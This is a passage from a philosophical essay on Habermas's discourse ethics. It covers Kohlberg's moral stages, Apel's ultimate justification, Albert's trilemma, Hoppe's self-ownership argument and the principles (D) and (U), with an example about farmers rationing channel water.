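Habermas describes his results as both "weakly transcendental" and fallible. The conditions he identifies are weakly transcendental because people who take part in the practice can't avoid them and at present have no alternative to them, though it is a contingent fact that human beings live this way. Our knowledge of these conditions is fallible, since any list of them is a hypothesis that may be mistaken. In the Princeton lectures Habermas counted intelligibility as a fourth validity claim, but he had dropped it by 1981. He could justify this revision without new evidence, on the conceptual ground that a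 sentence can be intelligible just by being grammatical, whereas truth, rightness and sincerity relate it to something outside language.

### Kohlberg's stages as corroboration

Chomsky thought that the basis of grammar is innate. Habermas did not think he needed so strong a claim, and preferred to treat competence as the result of learning, which might follow a definite order. For this he relied on the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. When someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one, young children typically say that there is now more water. Older children say the amount is the same and can explain why. Piaget took such changes to show that children pass through stages of reasoning, and that at each stage they can solve problems they could not solve at the one before.

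The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this idea to moral judgement. He read people short stories about moral conflicts and asked what the character should do. In the best-known story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist sells a drug that might save her for ten times what it cost him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to wait for the rest. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug and keeps asking why. Kohlberg assigned people to stages of moral development by the kind of reason they gave, so two people who gave opposite answers could be at the same stage.

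| Stage | What makes an action right | A reason someone might give about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he'll go to prison |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests and trading favours | He should, if he wants his wife around to look after him |
| 3 | Being a good person in the eyes of those close to one | He should, because a good husband would |
| 4 | Upholding law and social order | He shouldn't, because nobody is safe if people steal when they feel they must |
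| 5 | Respecting basic rights and rules that people could agree on | He should, because the right to life comes before property |
| 6 | Following principles that one could accept in anybody's place | He should, because even the druggist would agree if he were the one dying |

Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported the main evidence in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983). They interviewed 58 boys from the Chicago area, aged 10, 13 or 16 at the start, every three or four years for two decades. The participants moved up through the stages in order, without skipping any. They moved down between consecutive interviews in about 4 percent of cases, no more than scoring errors would produce. Only a small minority reached stage 5. Nobody reached stage 6, and Kohlberg's group stopped scoring it.

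Habermas wanted philosophers to explain what it means to judge from a moral point of view, and psychologists to use that explanation to describe how moral judgment develops as people grow up. If the resulting psychology works, the philosophy gains some indirect support. The Chicago study gives good evidence that moral reasoning develops in a regular order through the first four stages. But the moral principle Habermas defends, which asks what everyone affected could accept, resembles stage 6 far more than stage 4, so good evidence is missing for the stage that matters most to his argument. Kohlberg had also read Kant before he defined the highest stages. If he took the top stage from philosophy, its resemblance to Habermas's principle isn't independent support for that principle.

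### Gilligan's challenge and the later evidence

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, pointed out that he had built his scheme on interviews with boys. In *In a Different Voice* (1982) she described two eleven-year-olds discussing Heinz. Jake reasons that a life is worth more than money, so Heinz should steal. Amy wonders whether Heinz could borrow the money or talk to the druggist, and worries about what would happen to his wife if he went to prison. Kohlberg's scoring rates Jake higher. Gilligan thought Amy had a different conception of morality, concerned with care and preserving relationships, which the scoring wrongly rated as immature.

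Gilligan's readers often took her to mean that women score lower than men on Kohlberg's test. In 1984 Lawrence Walker reviewed the existing studies and found that the great majority reported no significant sex difference. Where adult men scored higher, they usually also had more education or better jobs. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde published a review combining 113 studies of whether people reason in terms of care or justice. They found that women leaned slightly towards care and men slightly towards justice, but most people used both.

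These reviews refute the idea that men and women have two separate moralities. They don't settle whether Kohlberg's stages leave out something important, because a scheme can neglect care in men and women equally. Habermas replied that Gilligan had confused justifying norms with other problems, such as applying them sensitively to a particular case. This fits some of what Amy says, but her suggestion that Heinz and the druggist should talk is arguably closer to discourse ethics than Jake's calculation, which he can do alone. Her suggestion nevertheless earns less credit on the test Habermas relied on, which is awkward for him.

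John Snarey's 1985 review covered 45 studies in 27 countries. Stages 1 to 4 appeared widely, as one would expect if they belong to normal human development. Stage 5 was rare nearly everywhere, and studies of traditional village societies found no cases of it. Snarey suspected that the scoring manual failed to recognize principled reasoning in people who put community above individual rights, as some members of Israeli kibbutzim did.

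A defender can say that people have the capacity for stage 5 but develop it only where their society calls for it, as with algebra. That may be true, but it weakens the comparison with grammar. Chomsky could rely on almost every adult to reject the same sentences, without first selecting a small group of advanced speakers.

### Whether a reconstruction can fail

Jørgen Pedersen thinks rational reconstruction offers a neglected way for philosophers and social scientists to work together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has also argued that Habermas never makes clear what would count as success or failure, so it is hard to know how to test a reconstruction. Habermas himself suggests that a good reconstruction should cohere with successful theories in other fields.

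Coherence with other theories constrains a reconstruction when those theories could have turned out differently. Kohlberg's participants might have skipped stages or gone backwards, and then Habermas would have lost some of his support. But he didn't always treat unfavorable findings as a loss of support. Some linguists had expected that the more complicated a sentence's grammatical derivation, the harder it would be to produce and understand. By the mid-1970s psychologists were abandoning this idea. Habermas said he wasn't certain how to judge the dispute, and suggested that the psychologists might have confused two kinds of research. They may have, but if he can always give that answer, Pedersen is right to ask for a clearer test.

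Apel, by contrast, thought Habermas conceded too much by calling the results of rational reconstruction fallible. Suppose a researcher claims to have refuted the idea that arguers owe one another reasons. She will have to present her evidence and answer criticism, so she relies on the idea she rejects. Apel concluded that it makes no sense to speak of falsifying the presuppositions of argument, and he argued from this that they have an ultimate justification.

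Habermas can reply that a description of a presupposition may be false even if the presupposition is unavoidable. The linguist's first rule about "herself" was wrong, but speakers kept following the correct one. Similarly, a philosopher might wrongly list something as a presupposition of argument, and others could persuade him to remove it while relying on the rest. This seems to me the better view, since Apel's point shows only that arguers can't reject every presupposition at once, not which ones they have.

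### From describing rules to justifying them

Even an accurate reconstruction describes only the rules people follow and does not show that they ought to follow them. The philosopher Herbert Schnädelbach pressed this difficulty in "The Transformation of Critical Theory" (1986). For example, an anthropologist could correctly reconstruct the code of a mafia family from its members' judgements about who deserves respect and who has to die, but this would not show that people ought to obey it.

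Habermas answers that a critic can hold a practice to the standards its participants rely on. Suppose Ben demands that Anna justify her rota, picks holes in her answers, and then refuses to defend his own rule. Anna can object by appealing to the standard Ben has just applied to her, without bringing in one of her own. Stahl, in *Habermas and the Project of Immanent Critique*, explains that Habermas sought an alternative both to a transcendental foundation and to a mere interpretation of the norms a society happens to have. Gaus (2013), in *Rationale Rekonstruktion als Methode politischer Theorie zwischen Gesellschaftskritik und empirischer Politikwissenschaft*, adds that political theorists have used reconstruction almost entirely for criticism and have overlooked its use in empirical research. The two uses are connected, because people may change what they do when someone points out that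 they are breaking a standard they rely on.

But a mafioso can also criticize his boss for breaking the family's code, so appealing to a practice's own standards isn't enough. Habermas must also show that people can't leave the practice of giving reasons as they could leave the mafia. He relies on the unavoidability thesis for this, but that thesis applies to whole societies, not to Ben's quarrel with Anna.

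## What anyone who argues already presupposes

Whether Ben can leave the practice of giving reasons matters only if taking part requires something of him. Habermas calls this practice discourse, and most talk isn't discourse. When the farmers shout to one another along the channel, they rely on a shared idea of who opens which gate and when. If Anna challenges that idea, they can't simply carry on. If they then examine it by giving reasons for and against it, they move from action to discourse. They want to restore the agreement they had or find a better one. Haggling over the price of a night's water isn't discourse, and neither is a debate in which each side plays to its own supporters.

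### Rules on three levels

Habermas took his list of rules from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who published them in 1978. He sorts them into three levels.

| Level | Rules | How Ben might break them |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Speakers don't contradict themselves, and they judge like cases alike | He calls it theft when Anna takes water out of turn, but not when he does |
| Procedural | Speakers assert only what they believe, and on request they give a reason or explain why they won't | He says the channel is leaking when he knows it isn't |
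| Against exclusion and coercion | Anyone able to speak and act may join in, question any claim, introduce any claim, and express wishes and needs; no pressure inside or outside the discussion may stop them | He holds the meeting on a night when the downstream farmers can't come |

The logical rules have no moral content, since someone can obey them all while swindling others. Habermas adds the last level of rules to keep out every influence except what he calls the "unforced force of the better argument". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list is only a sample, and he never gives a complete one.

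The rule about who may join in covers everybody who can argue, not just the twenty farmers. A passing surveyor may point out that water seeps away near the bottom of the channel, so equal turns don't deliver equal amounts. *Argumentative Discourse* (Kettner, 2017) defends this openness by arguing that if arguers could discount the people who raise a difficulty, they could make any disagreement disappear, and they would no longer be finding out which reasons are good. Kettner thinks the discussion also has to stay open over time. The farmers can't put the rota beyond question for ever, because they would need a reason for doing so, and someone could later question that reason.

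The right to express needs looks out of place beside the others. If Anna and Ben are arguing about whether the channel leaks, it doesn't matter how badly either of them wants water. The rule makes sense for practical discourse, which is about what people ought to do, because nobody can judge whether a rota is fair without knowing what the farmers need. But then it isn't a rule of argument in general, and a sceptic may suspect that the list already includes a moral assumption.

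### The ideal speech situation

In the early 1970s Habermas combined such conditions into what he called the ideal speech situation. In it, everyone has the same chance to open a discussion, to make and criticize claims, and to say what they feel and want. Nobody can give orders without being answerable to the others. He argued that if people agreed under these conditions, only the reasons could explain their agreement.

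Many readers mistook the ideal for a practical plan, and some found it alarming. Conservative critics in Germany warned of a terror like Robespierre's, in which intellectuals would condemn existing institutions for falling short of a perfect conversation. In his chapter in Benhabib and Dallmayr, Apel answers that no real discussion could match the ideal. Every meeting needs a time limit, an agenda, people to speak for those who can't attend, and usually someone in the chair. Free public debate also needs a state strong enough to protect it. If the farmers abolished the chair to end domination, the most forceful speaker would probably take over, and Apel expects much the same of a revolution that tries to replace government with permanent discussion. The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer, a former assistant of Habermas's, worried instead that ideal communication would put an end to communication,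 because people who understood one another perfectly would have nothing left to discuss.

Habermas came to regret the phrase because it suggested a state of affairs that people might one day bring about. He preferred to speak of presuppositions that people make whenever they argue. A miller who weighs grain assumes that the scale is accurate, although no scale is perfectly accurate. If he notices somebody's thumb on the pan, he throws out the result and weighs again. Likewise, Anna treats a discussion among the farmers as open and free of threats, and if she learns that Ben had warned two families to keep quiet, she no longer thinks the meeting settled anything. The presupposition is "counterfactual" because people rely on it although the facts never quite fit it.

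But the miller needs only a scale that is accurate enough for grain, and perhaps arguers, too, need only suppose that their discussion is good enough for the question at hand. Apel thinks they suppose more than that. He imagines a speaker who tries ever more eagerly to convince an audience that nobody can rise above personal peculiarities and shortcomings. Apel says that by trying to convince them, the speaker assumes they can rise above these. The speaker certainly assumes they can do so to some extent, but it is hard to see why he must assume they can do so completely. The weaker reading still supports Anna's complaint about the two families, and it lets her and Ben settle whether the sluice is stuck without consulting the other eighteen farms.

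### Testing for a performative contradiction

Habermas and Apel use the same test to find these presuppositions. They imagine someone denying a proposed rule of argument during an argument, and check whether he has to rely on the rule to deny it. If he does, he commits a performative contradiction, meaning that what he asserts conflicts with what the act of asserting it presupposes. A simple example of such a contradiction is "The sluice is stuck, but I don't believe it."

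The rule against exclusion is one example. Ben tells Anna, "We've shown that my rule is fair, and we did it by keeping the critics out of the meeting." By claiming to have shown this, he invites her to rely on the result, but he also tells her that nobody tested it against the objections most likely to defeat it. She can fairly reply that they haven't shown anything yet.

Habermas says that a speaker can't properly claim to have convinced someone by lying or by shutting out critics, and ought to say instead that he talked the other person into it. A critic may answer that this is just a fact about the word "convince". The sentence "I got them to believe it by keeping the critics out" is consistent, and it may be an accurate report. A speaker who describes excluding critics, or even boasts about it, contradicts himself only if he also presents the result as justified, as Ben does to Anna.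 This is true whichever verb he uses.

A more doubtful case is the thesis that argument is only a struggle for power, in which people try to win others over. Kettner imagines a listener asking a cynic who holds this thesis why she should believe it. If the thesis is true, any reply he gives is another move in the struggle and not a reason. She therefore has to suppose both that he means to offer her a reason and that he can't mean to. Kettner concludes that the cynic has dropped out of the discussion he seemed to be joining.

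The cynic can easily escape by claiming only that most argument is like this. Even his stronger thesis may be true, just as "Everyone is dead" could one day be true although nobody could then assert it. In 1968 the philosopher Barry Stroud raised this as a general problem for transcendental arguments, which may show what people have to believe without showing that it is true. Kettner replies that this distinction doesn't apply to the norms of argument. If anyone who doubts a norm has to acknowledge it in order to doubt it, then the norm is valid for everyone who argues, and its validity consists in nothing more than that. This reply depends on his view that arguers themselves establish what is valid, which a believer in independent moral facts will reject. It also doesn't answer the cynic, whose thesis is about what people are really doing when they argue, because arguers can hardly establish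 that by presupposing it.

### Apel's two communities

Apel wants to derive a proof from the test. He starts by claiming that anyone who argues belongs to two communities. One is the real communication community, the people she learned to speak from and can actually argue with. The other is an ideal and unlimited communication community, whose members would all understand one another's arguments and judge them as equals. Apel thinks people can't help belonging to both, even when they think alone. When Descartes shut himself away and tried to doubt everything, he found that he couldn't doubt that he was thinking. But he doubted in a language he had learned from other people, and he meant his conclusion to hold for them as well.

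Apel's argument, set out in steps, is roughly this:

1. Someone who claims that a statement is true, or that a norm is right, claims that it holds for everybody and not just for those who already agree.
2. She can make good this claim only with arguments that would survive anyone's objections.
3. So in arguing she has to recognize all possible arguers as having an equal right to object.
4. Someone who argues against this makes a claim of his own, so he already recognizes the right he is denying.
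5. Nobody, then, can dispute the norm of equal recognition without relying on it.
6. A norm that nobody can dispute without relying on it is finally justified, and it needs no further proof.

The first step is plausible, since it would be strange for Anna to say that killing innocent people is wrong, but only for her and her friends. Apel infers from it that nobody can assert something as true while denying that people could, even in principle, agree on it. Arguers need not expect to agree, though. Ben can say that his neighbours will never see the truth, because he is only making a prediction about them. People who still disagree after a proper discussion may have learned exactly where they differ and why, which Kettner counts as a respectable result of argument.

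Apel calls the conclusion an ultimate justification. Because people keep assuming an ideal community while living in a real one that falls short of it, he also infers that they have a long-term duty to narrow the gap. A separate part of his ethics covers how they should do this while others lie and threaten.

### Albert's trilemma

The German philosopher Hans Albert, a follower of Karl Popper, denied that anyone could give a final justification for anything. Suppose Anna says that the rota is fair because it treats the farmers equally, and Ben asks why they should be treated equally. She gives a reason, and he asks for the reason behind it. She can continue without end (an infinite regress), return to something she has already said (a logical circle), or at some point refuse to go further (a dogma). Albert concluded that every attempt at a final justification leads to one of these three outcomes.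 He named this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair, and recommended that people give up the search for foundations and keep all their beliefs open to criticism.

Apel replies that the trilemma follows only if justifying a statement always means deriving it from another one. Albert takes this for granted, and Apel considers that assumption itself a dogma. Apel concedes that any logical proof of the norm of equal recognition would be circular, because every proof is an argument and everyone who argues presupposes the norm. Anyone who makes a criticism, including Albert, presupposes it too. Apel therefore takes the circularity as a sign that the norm is unavoidable. Aristotle responded similarly to people who denied the principle of non-contradiction. He asked them only to say something definite, since they would need the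 principle to do it.

This is a good answer to the charge of dogmatism, since Apel doesn't just refuse to give further reasons. It is less clear that a presupposition is justified because it is unavoidable. People can't reason without trusting their memory, at least for the few seconds between premise and conclusion, and nobody thinks this makes memory reliable. Apel could reply that we can at least check memory against records, whereas we have nothing outside argument to check its norms against. That is probably true, but it only explains why we can't do better, and Albert could accept it without calling the result a proof.

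Apel also assumes that people ought to avoid performative contradictions. Carl Friedrich Gethmann and Rainer Hegselmann asked in 1977 what justifies this principle. Apel replies, as he did to Albert, that it needs no derivation because anyone who seriously argues already relies on it. Kettner adds that if arguers tolerated such contradictions, people would lose their only impartial way of settling disputed claims. Most people have good reason to avoid that serious loss, but it is a loss only to those who want impartial settlements. Ben, who controls the water, may do better without them.

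### Habermas's weaker use of the test

Habermas thought the test identifies the rules of argument but doesn't justify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the philosopher Christoph Lumer's claim that Habermas attempted an ultimate justification in an early manuscript of his book on discourse ethics but later dropped it.

In the published version, Habermas uses performative contradictions as evidence, much as linguists use sentences that speakers reject. Anna's rejection of Ben's boast about the meeting is evidence that people who argue rely on a rule against exclusion, but it doesn't prove that they ought to. Habermas thinks this evidence is enough because people have no alternative to arguing. He also thinks ordinary moral convictions don't need a philosopher's proof.

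Habermas relies on the fact that human beings can't live without communicative action. Apel agrees that this is a fact but finds it insufficient, because someone could accept it and still ask why it should bind him. Apel thinks the only way to answer him is to get him to reflect on what he is doing as he asks. Apel's criticism of Habermas is fair, but his own answer applies to the questioner only because he is asking a question, which leaves open whether it still applies when he stops.

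### The sceptic who won't argue

Aristotle thought that a person who refused to say anything was no better than a plant, and that it would be absurd to look for an argument against him. Apel takes a similar view. He separates whether a norm is valid from whether people decide to follow it. A person who rejects reason has decided not to follow the norm, and this no more refutes it than a burglary refutes the law against theft.

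Habermas also tried to answer the silent sceptic. He argued that the sceptic can refuse to join in philosophical argument but can't withdraw from everyday life. The sceptic grew up among people who made claims on him and answered his, and he still lives with such people. According to Habermas, if he tried to cut himself off from this shared life for good, the result would be mental illness or suicide.

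This reply is powerful against someone who withdraws from everything, but Ben still argues with his wife about their daughter's school and with the mechanic about his pump. He refuses only to discuss the water with Anna, and he is in no danger of going mad. The reply establishes only that he knows how to give reasons and has chosen not to give her any.

The farmer who won't argue can't claim that his rule is fair, and he can't answer the other farmers when they find good reasons for the rota. A philosopher who writes books defending moral scepticism would find this crippling, but a farmer who controls the sluice may not mind much.

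### From arguing to acting

Suppose, though, that Ben does argue and keeps every rule. He listens to all the farmers, answers their objections and threatens nobody. If he then opens the sluice that night, it isn't obvious that he has contradicted himself.

In his 1983 essay, Habermas argued against Apel that even if people can't avoid certain rules within discourse, it isn't self-evident that the same rules are valid for what they do outside it. His own argument for a moral principle therefore needs a further premise about what it means to justify a norm.

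Wellmer pressed the point further in *Ethics and Dialogue*, published in German in 1986. He thought the obligation arguers have to one another as arguers is not to suppress an argument. This obligation concerns arguments, whoever makes them, and so differs from moral obligations, which concern people regardless of what arguments they have. A mathematician who learns of an error in her proof from an anonymous note has to take account of the error, but she doesn't acquire any duties to the person who wrote the note. The obligation also doesn't determine whom she has to argue with or when she may stop. If Wellmer is right, the problem in Apel's argument begins at its third step, where Apel moves from answering objections to recognizing the people who might raise them.

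A slave owner who enjoys philosophy might debate with one of his slaves every evening, concede whenever the slave has the better argument, and send him back to the fields in the morning. A defender of Apel will correctly point out that the slave isn't free to object if he may be flogged for it, so the rule against coercion also applies to what happens after the debate. But the owner can satisfy that rule by promising never to punish the slave for anything he says, without freeing him. Similarly, Ben may not close the channel to punish Anna for speaking, but nothing so far forbids him to take the water because his beans are dying.

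Apel answered this objection in his chapter in Benhabib and Dallmayr. He says argumentative discourse is the only place where people can justify disputed claims from any area of life, so it isn't just one activity among many, with rules that apply only to those who happen to be engaged in it. Anyone who seriously asks what is right has therefore already accepted the norms of discourse as the basis for an answer. This includes Anna and Ben if they want a justified answer about who may take the water, and not merely a deal or a fight.

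The reply establishes that Ben can't have a private method for showing that his rule is fair. It also makes the slave owner's position look worse, because if he seriously asks whether slavery is right, he has to include the slave in the discussion, and the slave is very unlikely to agree. But the reply doesn't establish that the owner must raise the question, or that he must stop using slaves until he has an answer. For that, he would need to accept that people may treat others only in ways they can justify to them. Many people accept this moral principle, but Apel hasn't shown that argument presupposes it.

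Kettner, who defends Apel's method, makes a similar distinction between a thin morality that belongs to argument itself, which he thinks is valid for everyone, and a broader commitment to settle human affairs by argument, which the thin morality doesn't imply. Schelkshorn, in *Dialogical reason and the foundations of intercultural ethics*, accuses discourse ethics of an "intellectualistic fallacy", the reduction of morality to norms of discourse. He would rather start from the preservation of human life and some view of what is good for human beings. His complaint has some force. If Ben lets the families at the bottom of the channel go hungry, his main fault is surely not that he has overlooked their arguments. A defender could answer that discourse ethics explains how to justify the norm against letting them starve, and that the reason it is wrong to do so belongs to the content of the norm.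 But this answer depends on the disputed step from argument to norms of action.

### Hoppe's argument for self-ownership

Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German economist who wrote his doctoral thesis under Habermas in Frankfurt, later became a radical libertarian and used the same method to reach conclusions that Habermas would have rejected. In 1988, he argued in the magazine *Liberty* that nobody can consistently dispute the right to private property.

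Hoppe begins by observing that people need their bodies to argue. Anna can't put a point to Ben unless she controls her own mouth, hands and brain, and if Ben wants her to agree freely, he has to leave that control to her. From this Hoppe infers that everyone who argues presupposes that each person has an exclusive right to his or her own body. A socialist who argues against self-ownership would then contradict himself in Apel's sense. Hoppe adds that nobody could argue for long without food and somewhere to stand, so arguers must also presuppose a right to acquire unowned things by using them first. He concludes that libertarian property rights are the only norms anyone can justify by argument. The Belgian legal philosopher Frank Van Dun had worked out a similar position a few years earlier.

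If this argument works, the water may belong to Ben because his grandfather was the first to draw water from the stream, and Anna refutes herself when she demands a share.

Other libertarians were among the critics who found flaws in this argument. Robert Murphy and Gene Callahan pointed out in 2006 that using something isn't the same as owning it. A tenant can argue in a rented room without presupposing that he owns it, and a prisoner can argue with his guard, and even win, without either of them presupposing that the prisoner is free to go. At most, Anna and Ben have to grant each other control over as much of their own bodies as they need for arguing, for as long as they argue. It doesn't follow that Anna has any right to her body the next morning, let alone that Ben has a right to the stream.

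An egalitarian can also start from the premise that arguers have to eat, and say that whoever argues presupposes everyone's right to a share of the harvest, so Ben contradicts himself when he denies that right. This argument is no better or worse than Hoppe's. Both turn something people need in order to argue into a right that is supposed to hold when nobody is arguing.

Apel's defenders can fairly say that his norm differs from a right to food. Food is a physical condition of arguing, and Ben can argue against a right to it without relying on that right, but he can't consistently ask Anna to accept his reasons while telling her that hers don't count. So the test separates the two cases, as long as the proposed presupposition concerns how arguers treat one another's reasons. Hoppe's argument goes wrong when he moves from such a presupposition to property. Anyone who moves from it to equal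 shares of water, or to a duty to act only on norms that everybody could accept, needs a reason that wouldn't also support Hoppe's conclusion.

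## The discourse principle and the universalization principle

Habermas thinks that the rules of argument, together with some additional premises, lead to a test for norms, and that people must argue to find out which norms pass it. In his view, the rules themselves yield no norm about property or water. Hoppe, by contrast, drew a conclusion about property directly from what arguers need. Habermas stated his test in two principles, the discourse principle (D) and the universalization principle (U), and reworded both in the 1990s.

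### The two principles and how they changed

In the 1983 version of the discourse principle (D), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone who takes part in practical discourse about it approves of it or could approve of it. (D) ties validity to agreement but doesn't help participants find a rule they could agree on, so Habermas added the universalization principle (U). Under the 1983 version of (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept the likely consequences of its general observance, including side effects, for how well each person's interests are met. They must also prefer these consequences to those of any other known way of regulating the matter.

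The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives later versions of both principles. Under the 1992 version of (D), an action norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Under the 1996 version of (U), a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each person's interests and value-orientations.

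| | 1983 | 1990s | What the change does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of (D) | The principle of discourse ethics | All "action norms", including legal ones | (D) becomes neutral between morality and law |
| Link between (U) and validity | Every valid norm has to pass | A norm is valid "if and only if" it passes | Passing becomes sufficient as well as necessary |
| What people consider under (U) | Everyone's interests | Each person's interests and "value-orientations" | Convictions about how to live count alongside needs |
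| Acceptance under (U) | All affected can accept the results | All could accept them freely and "jointly" | A set of separate, private yeses is no longer enough |
| Alternatives under (U) | People prefer the results to those of known alternatives | No such clause | A norm no longer has to beat its rivals explicitly |

The new (D) applies to law as well as morality. Suppose the valley's council charges each farm forty euros a year for the upkeep of the channel. Nobody thinks morality requires forty euros rather than forty-five, but the farmers can still ask whether they could all agree to the charge after a proper discussion. (D) covers this question and leaves open what kind of argument they should use to answer it. Habermas wrote that he realized only in retrospect that (U) applies this broader principle specifically to morality. In 1983 he inferred (D) from (U), but later he began with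 (D).

A deal alone isn't enough for (D). If the families at the bottom of the channel accept Ben's terms only because he would otherwise close the sluice, the rule fails to satisfy (D).

The later version of (U) uses the words "if and only if", so any norm that passes the test is valid. In the 1983 version, a norm that passed might still have been wrong for another reason. The change creates a problem, because the farmers could all freely accept a rule that they paint their sluices green, and it would be odd to say that morality then demands green sluices. Habermas can answer that he assumes people already know what a moral norm is, and that (U) only separates the valid ones from the invalid ones. In that case, (U) doesn't explain what makes a norm moral.

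The later (U) omits the clause about alternatives, which causes a different problem. If the farmers could accept either of two incompatible rotas, both would be valid. But in practice people seldom decide whether they can accept a rule without considering the alternatives, so accepting a rule probably still involves comparing it with them.

### Norms, interests, and the people affected

A norm is a general rule about what people in a certain kind of situation ought to do, and it can be in force without being valid. Epoché Magazine's *On The Validity of Normative Life* (2023) contrasts norms with facts. If it is a fact that iron is magnetic, then it is true that iron is magnetic, but the farmers may have followed Ben's rule for a century and still wonder whether it is right. The article illustrates the universalization principle (U) with friends choosing between a holiday in Wellington, which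 has a concert they all want to hear but poor weather, and one in Auckland, which has a maritime museum but is harder to get around. This shows well how people weigh consequences and alternatives, but it is a poor example of a moral norm because a friend who dislikes the choice can stay at home.

An interest is anything a person needs or wants that the norm might help or harm. Habermas doesn't treat interests as fixed. In his introduction to Habermas's essays, McCarthy writes that people can discuss and transform their needs in argument. For example, a farmer who thinks he needs to flood his field may learn from a neighbour that drip irrigation would be enough. Value-orientations are convictions about what is worth having or being, such as a family's wish to keep farming the land where its grandparents are buried. Habermas included them so that argument would not push aside the outlooks of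 particular people or groups.

"All affected" means everyone whose interests the norm would affect, whether or not they have a vote. For the channel, this could include anglers on the river below and the people who will farm the valley in fifty years.

"General observance" means people consider what would happen if everyone followed the norm. This stops Ben from defending his rule on the ground that most of his neighbours are too polite to use it. But it leaves out what happens when some people break the norm. If everyone followed a norm against ever using force, the results would be good and everyone could accept them, yet few people think that someone under attack must therefore not defend herself. Habermas answers that nobody can reasonably expect a person to follow a valid norm that others ignore, and this is one of his reasons for thinking morality needs the support of law.

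### Rationing water in a drought

Suppose the farms fall into three groups of about equal size, at the head, middle and bottom of the channel. Ben is in the head group and Anna is in the middle one. In a drought, the farmers consider two rules. Under the first, the head and middle groups take what they need and the bottom group gets what is left. Under the second, all the farmers take turns watering. The numbers measure how well each group fares, not how many litres it receives.

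| Rule | Head | Middle | Bottom | Sum | Groups that prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper farms first | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Turns | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 1 |

A utilitarian, who thinks the right rule is the one with the greatest total benefit, chooses the first rule because its total is 21 and the second's is 18. He can't object that water matters more to people who have little, because the scale already accounts for that. A majority vote would also select the first rule if people voted for their own benefit, even if the bottom group got nothing. The utilitarian does count the bottom group's loss of five, but he thinks the others' gain of eight outweighs it.

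To apply (U), the farmers have to consider what each rule does to each group and whether they can answer one another's objections. The bottom group objects to the first rule because its harvest would fail. The upper groups can point to their eight extra units, but the bottom group can fairly reply that other people's gains don't explain why it should be the one to go without. Ben objects to taking turns because his group would lose four units. The bottom group can answer that his group would still have six, while he wants to leave them with one. If Ben says only that he would rather have ten, his reason can't help them choose, because anyone could say the same for a rule that favours them. On these facts, taking turns survives these objections and the first rule doesn't.

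Taking turns isn't justified by the fact that all three groups end up with six, however. Suppose the upper groups could follow the first rule and then compensate the bottom group, each giving up three units so that everyone had seven. Nobody would then have much reason to insist on turns, and the 1983 clause about known alternatives would rule them out. Compensation may not work, though, since money can't restore a dead orchard.

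An unequal rule can also pass. Water seeps away near the bottom, so the upper groups have to give up a lot to add a little there, and a third rule might yield 9, 9 and 5. Whether the bottom group can reasonably refuse this rule depends on more than the numbers. If its members planted almonds, which need a lot of water, after all three groups had agreed not to, Ben can fairly reply that they would have done better by keeping the agreement. He can't say this if they planted the same crops as everybody else. The numbers are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the numbers couldn't distinguish them.

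Ben might refuse anyway. If (U) gave everyone a veto, he could block every rule but his own, and the custom that suits him would continue. Habermas avoids this by considering what people could accept when only reasons count. But the farmers then have to judge whether Ben's refusal is reasonable, and (U) gives them no standard for judging that. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose approach McCarthy compares with Habermas's, faces a similar difficulty because he ties morality to principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Habermas relies on the exchange of objections to expose the bad ones. This works well enough against someone who merely prefers ten to six, but it may not when Ben says that his grandparents dug the channel and the others reply that they have maintained it ever since.

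### Willing alone and willing together

Each farmer could apply Kant's test to these rules by himself. Habermas likes to quote McCarthy's summary of the difference: the emphasis moves from "what each can will without contradiction" to "what all can will in agreement". Twenty farmers who applied Kant's test separately could all approve the same rule without reaching an agreement with one another. (U) requires each of them to consider how the rule looks to the others and to accept it for reasons he could give them.

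Interests also play a larger part in (U) than in Kant's ethics. For Kant, a person who acts morally adopts a maxim because it has the form of a universal law. Under (U), people accept a norm partly because of its content, so the failed harvest at the bottom of the channel bears on whether the norm is valid. Habermas compares (U) with the principle of induction rather than presenting it as a command. Scientists use induction to move from particular observations to general laws, and arguers use (U) to move from a norm's effects on each person to a conclusion about its validity.

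Habermas adapted the idea of ideal role taking from George Herbert Mead, in which a person puts herself in the place of everyone whose interests are at stake and asks what would be good for all of them. Mead thought that people who do this develop a "larger self", which identifies with the interests of others. Adam Smith had instead advised viewing both parties' interests through the eyes of a third person who has no connection with either. As Finlayson explains in *Does Hegel's Critique of Kant's Moral Theory Apply to Discourse Ethics?*, Habermas wants people to take on others' interests from the inside without detaching themselves from their own.

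Ben may get this wrong by imagining himself at the bottom of the channel with his own savings and his own indifference to the place, and conclude that he would sell up and move to town. The families who live there can tell him that they lack his savings and care about the place. For this reason Habermas thinks that role taking requires more than empathy, and that participants must be willing to revise how they describe themselves and one another. For example, Ben may have to stop calling his neighbours inefficient, and they may have to stop calling him a thief.

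Seyla Benhabib feared that a morality restricted to justice would overlook the "concrete other", the particular person with a history and attachments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this refutes Habermas, because nobody would gain anything by exchanging perspectives with people in general. That seems right about the exchange, but the resulting norm still has to apply to everyone alike.

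### Pragmatic, ethical and moral questions

When Anna wonders which pump to buy, she has a pragmatic question, because she knows what she wants and is looking for the best way to get it. When she wonders whether to give up farming, she has what Habermas calls an ethical question, which concerns the life that is good for her, given who she is and wants to be. Communities have ethical questions too, such as whether the valley should remain a farming valley. Moral questions, such as how to share the water, concern what is equally in everyone's interest. Habermas thinks that ethical answers hold only for one person or for a community with shared values, whereas moral answers hold for everyone, and that no ethical value can outweigh a moral norm.

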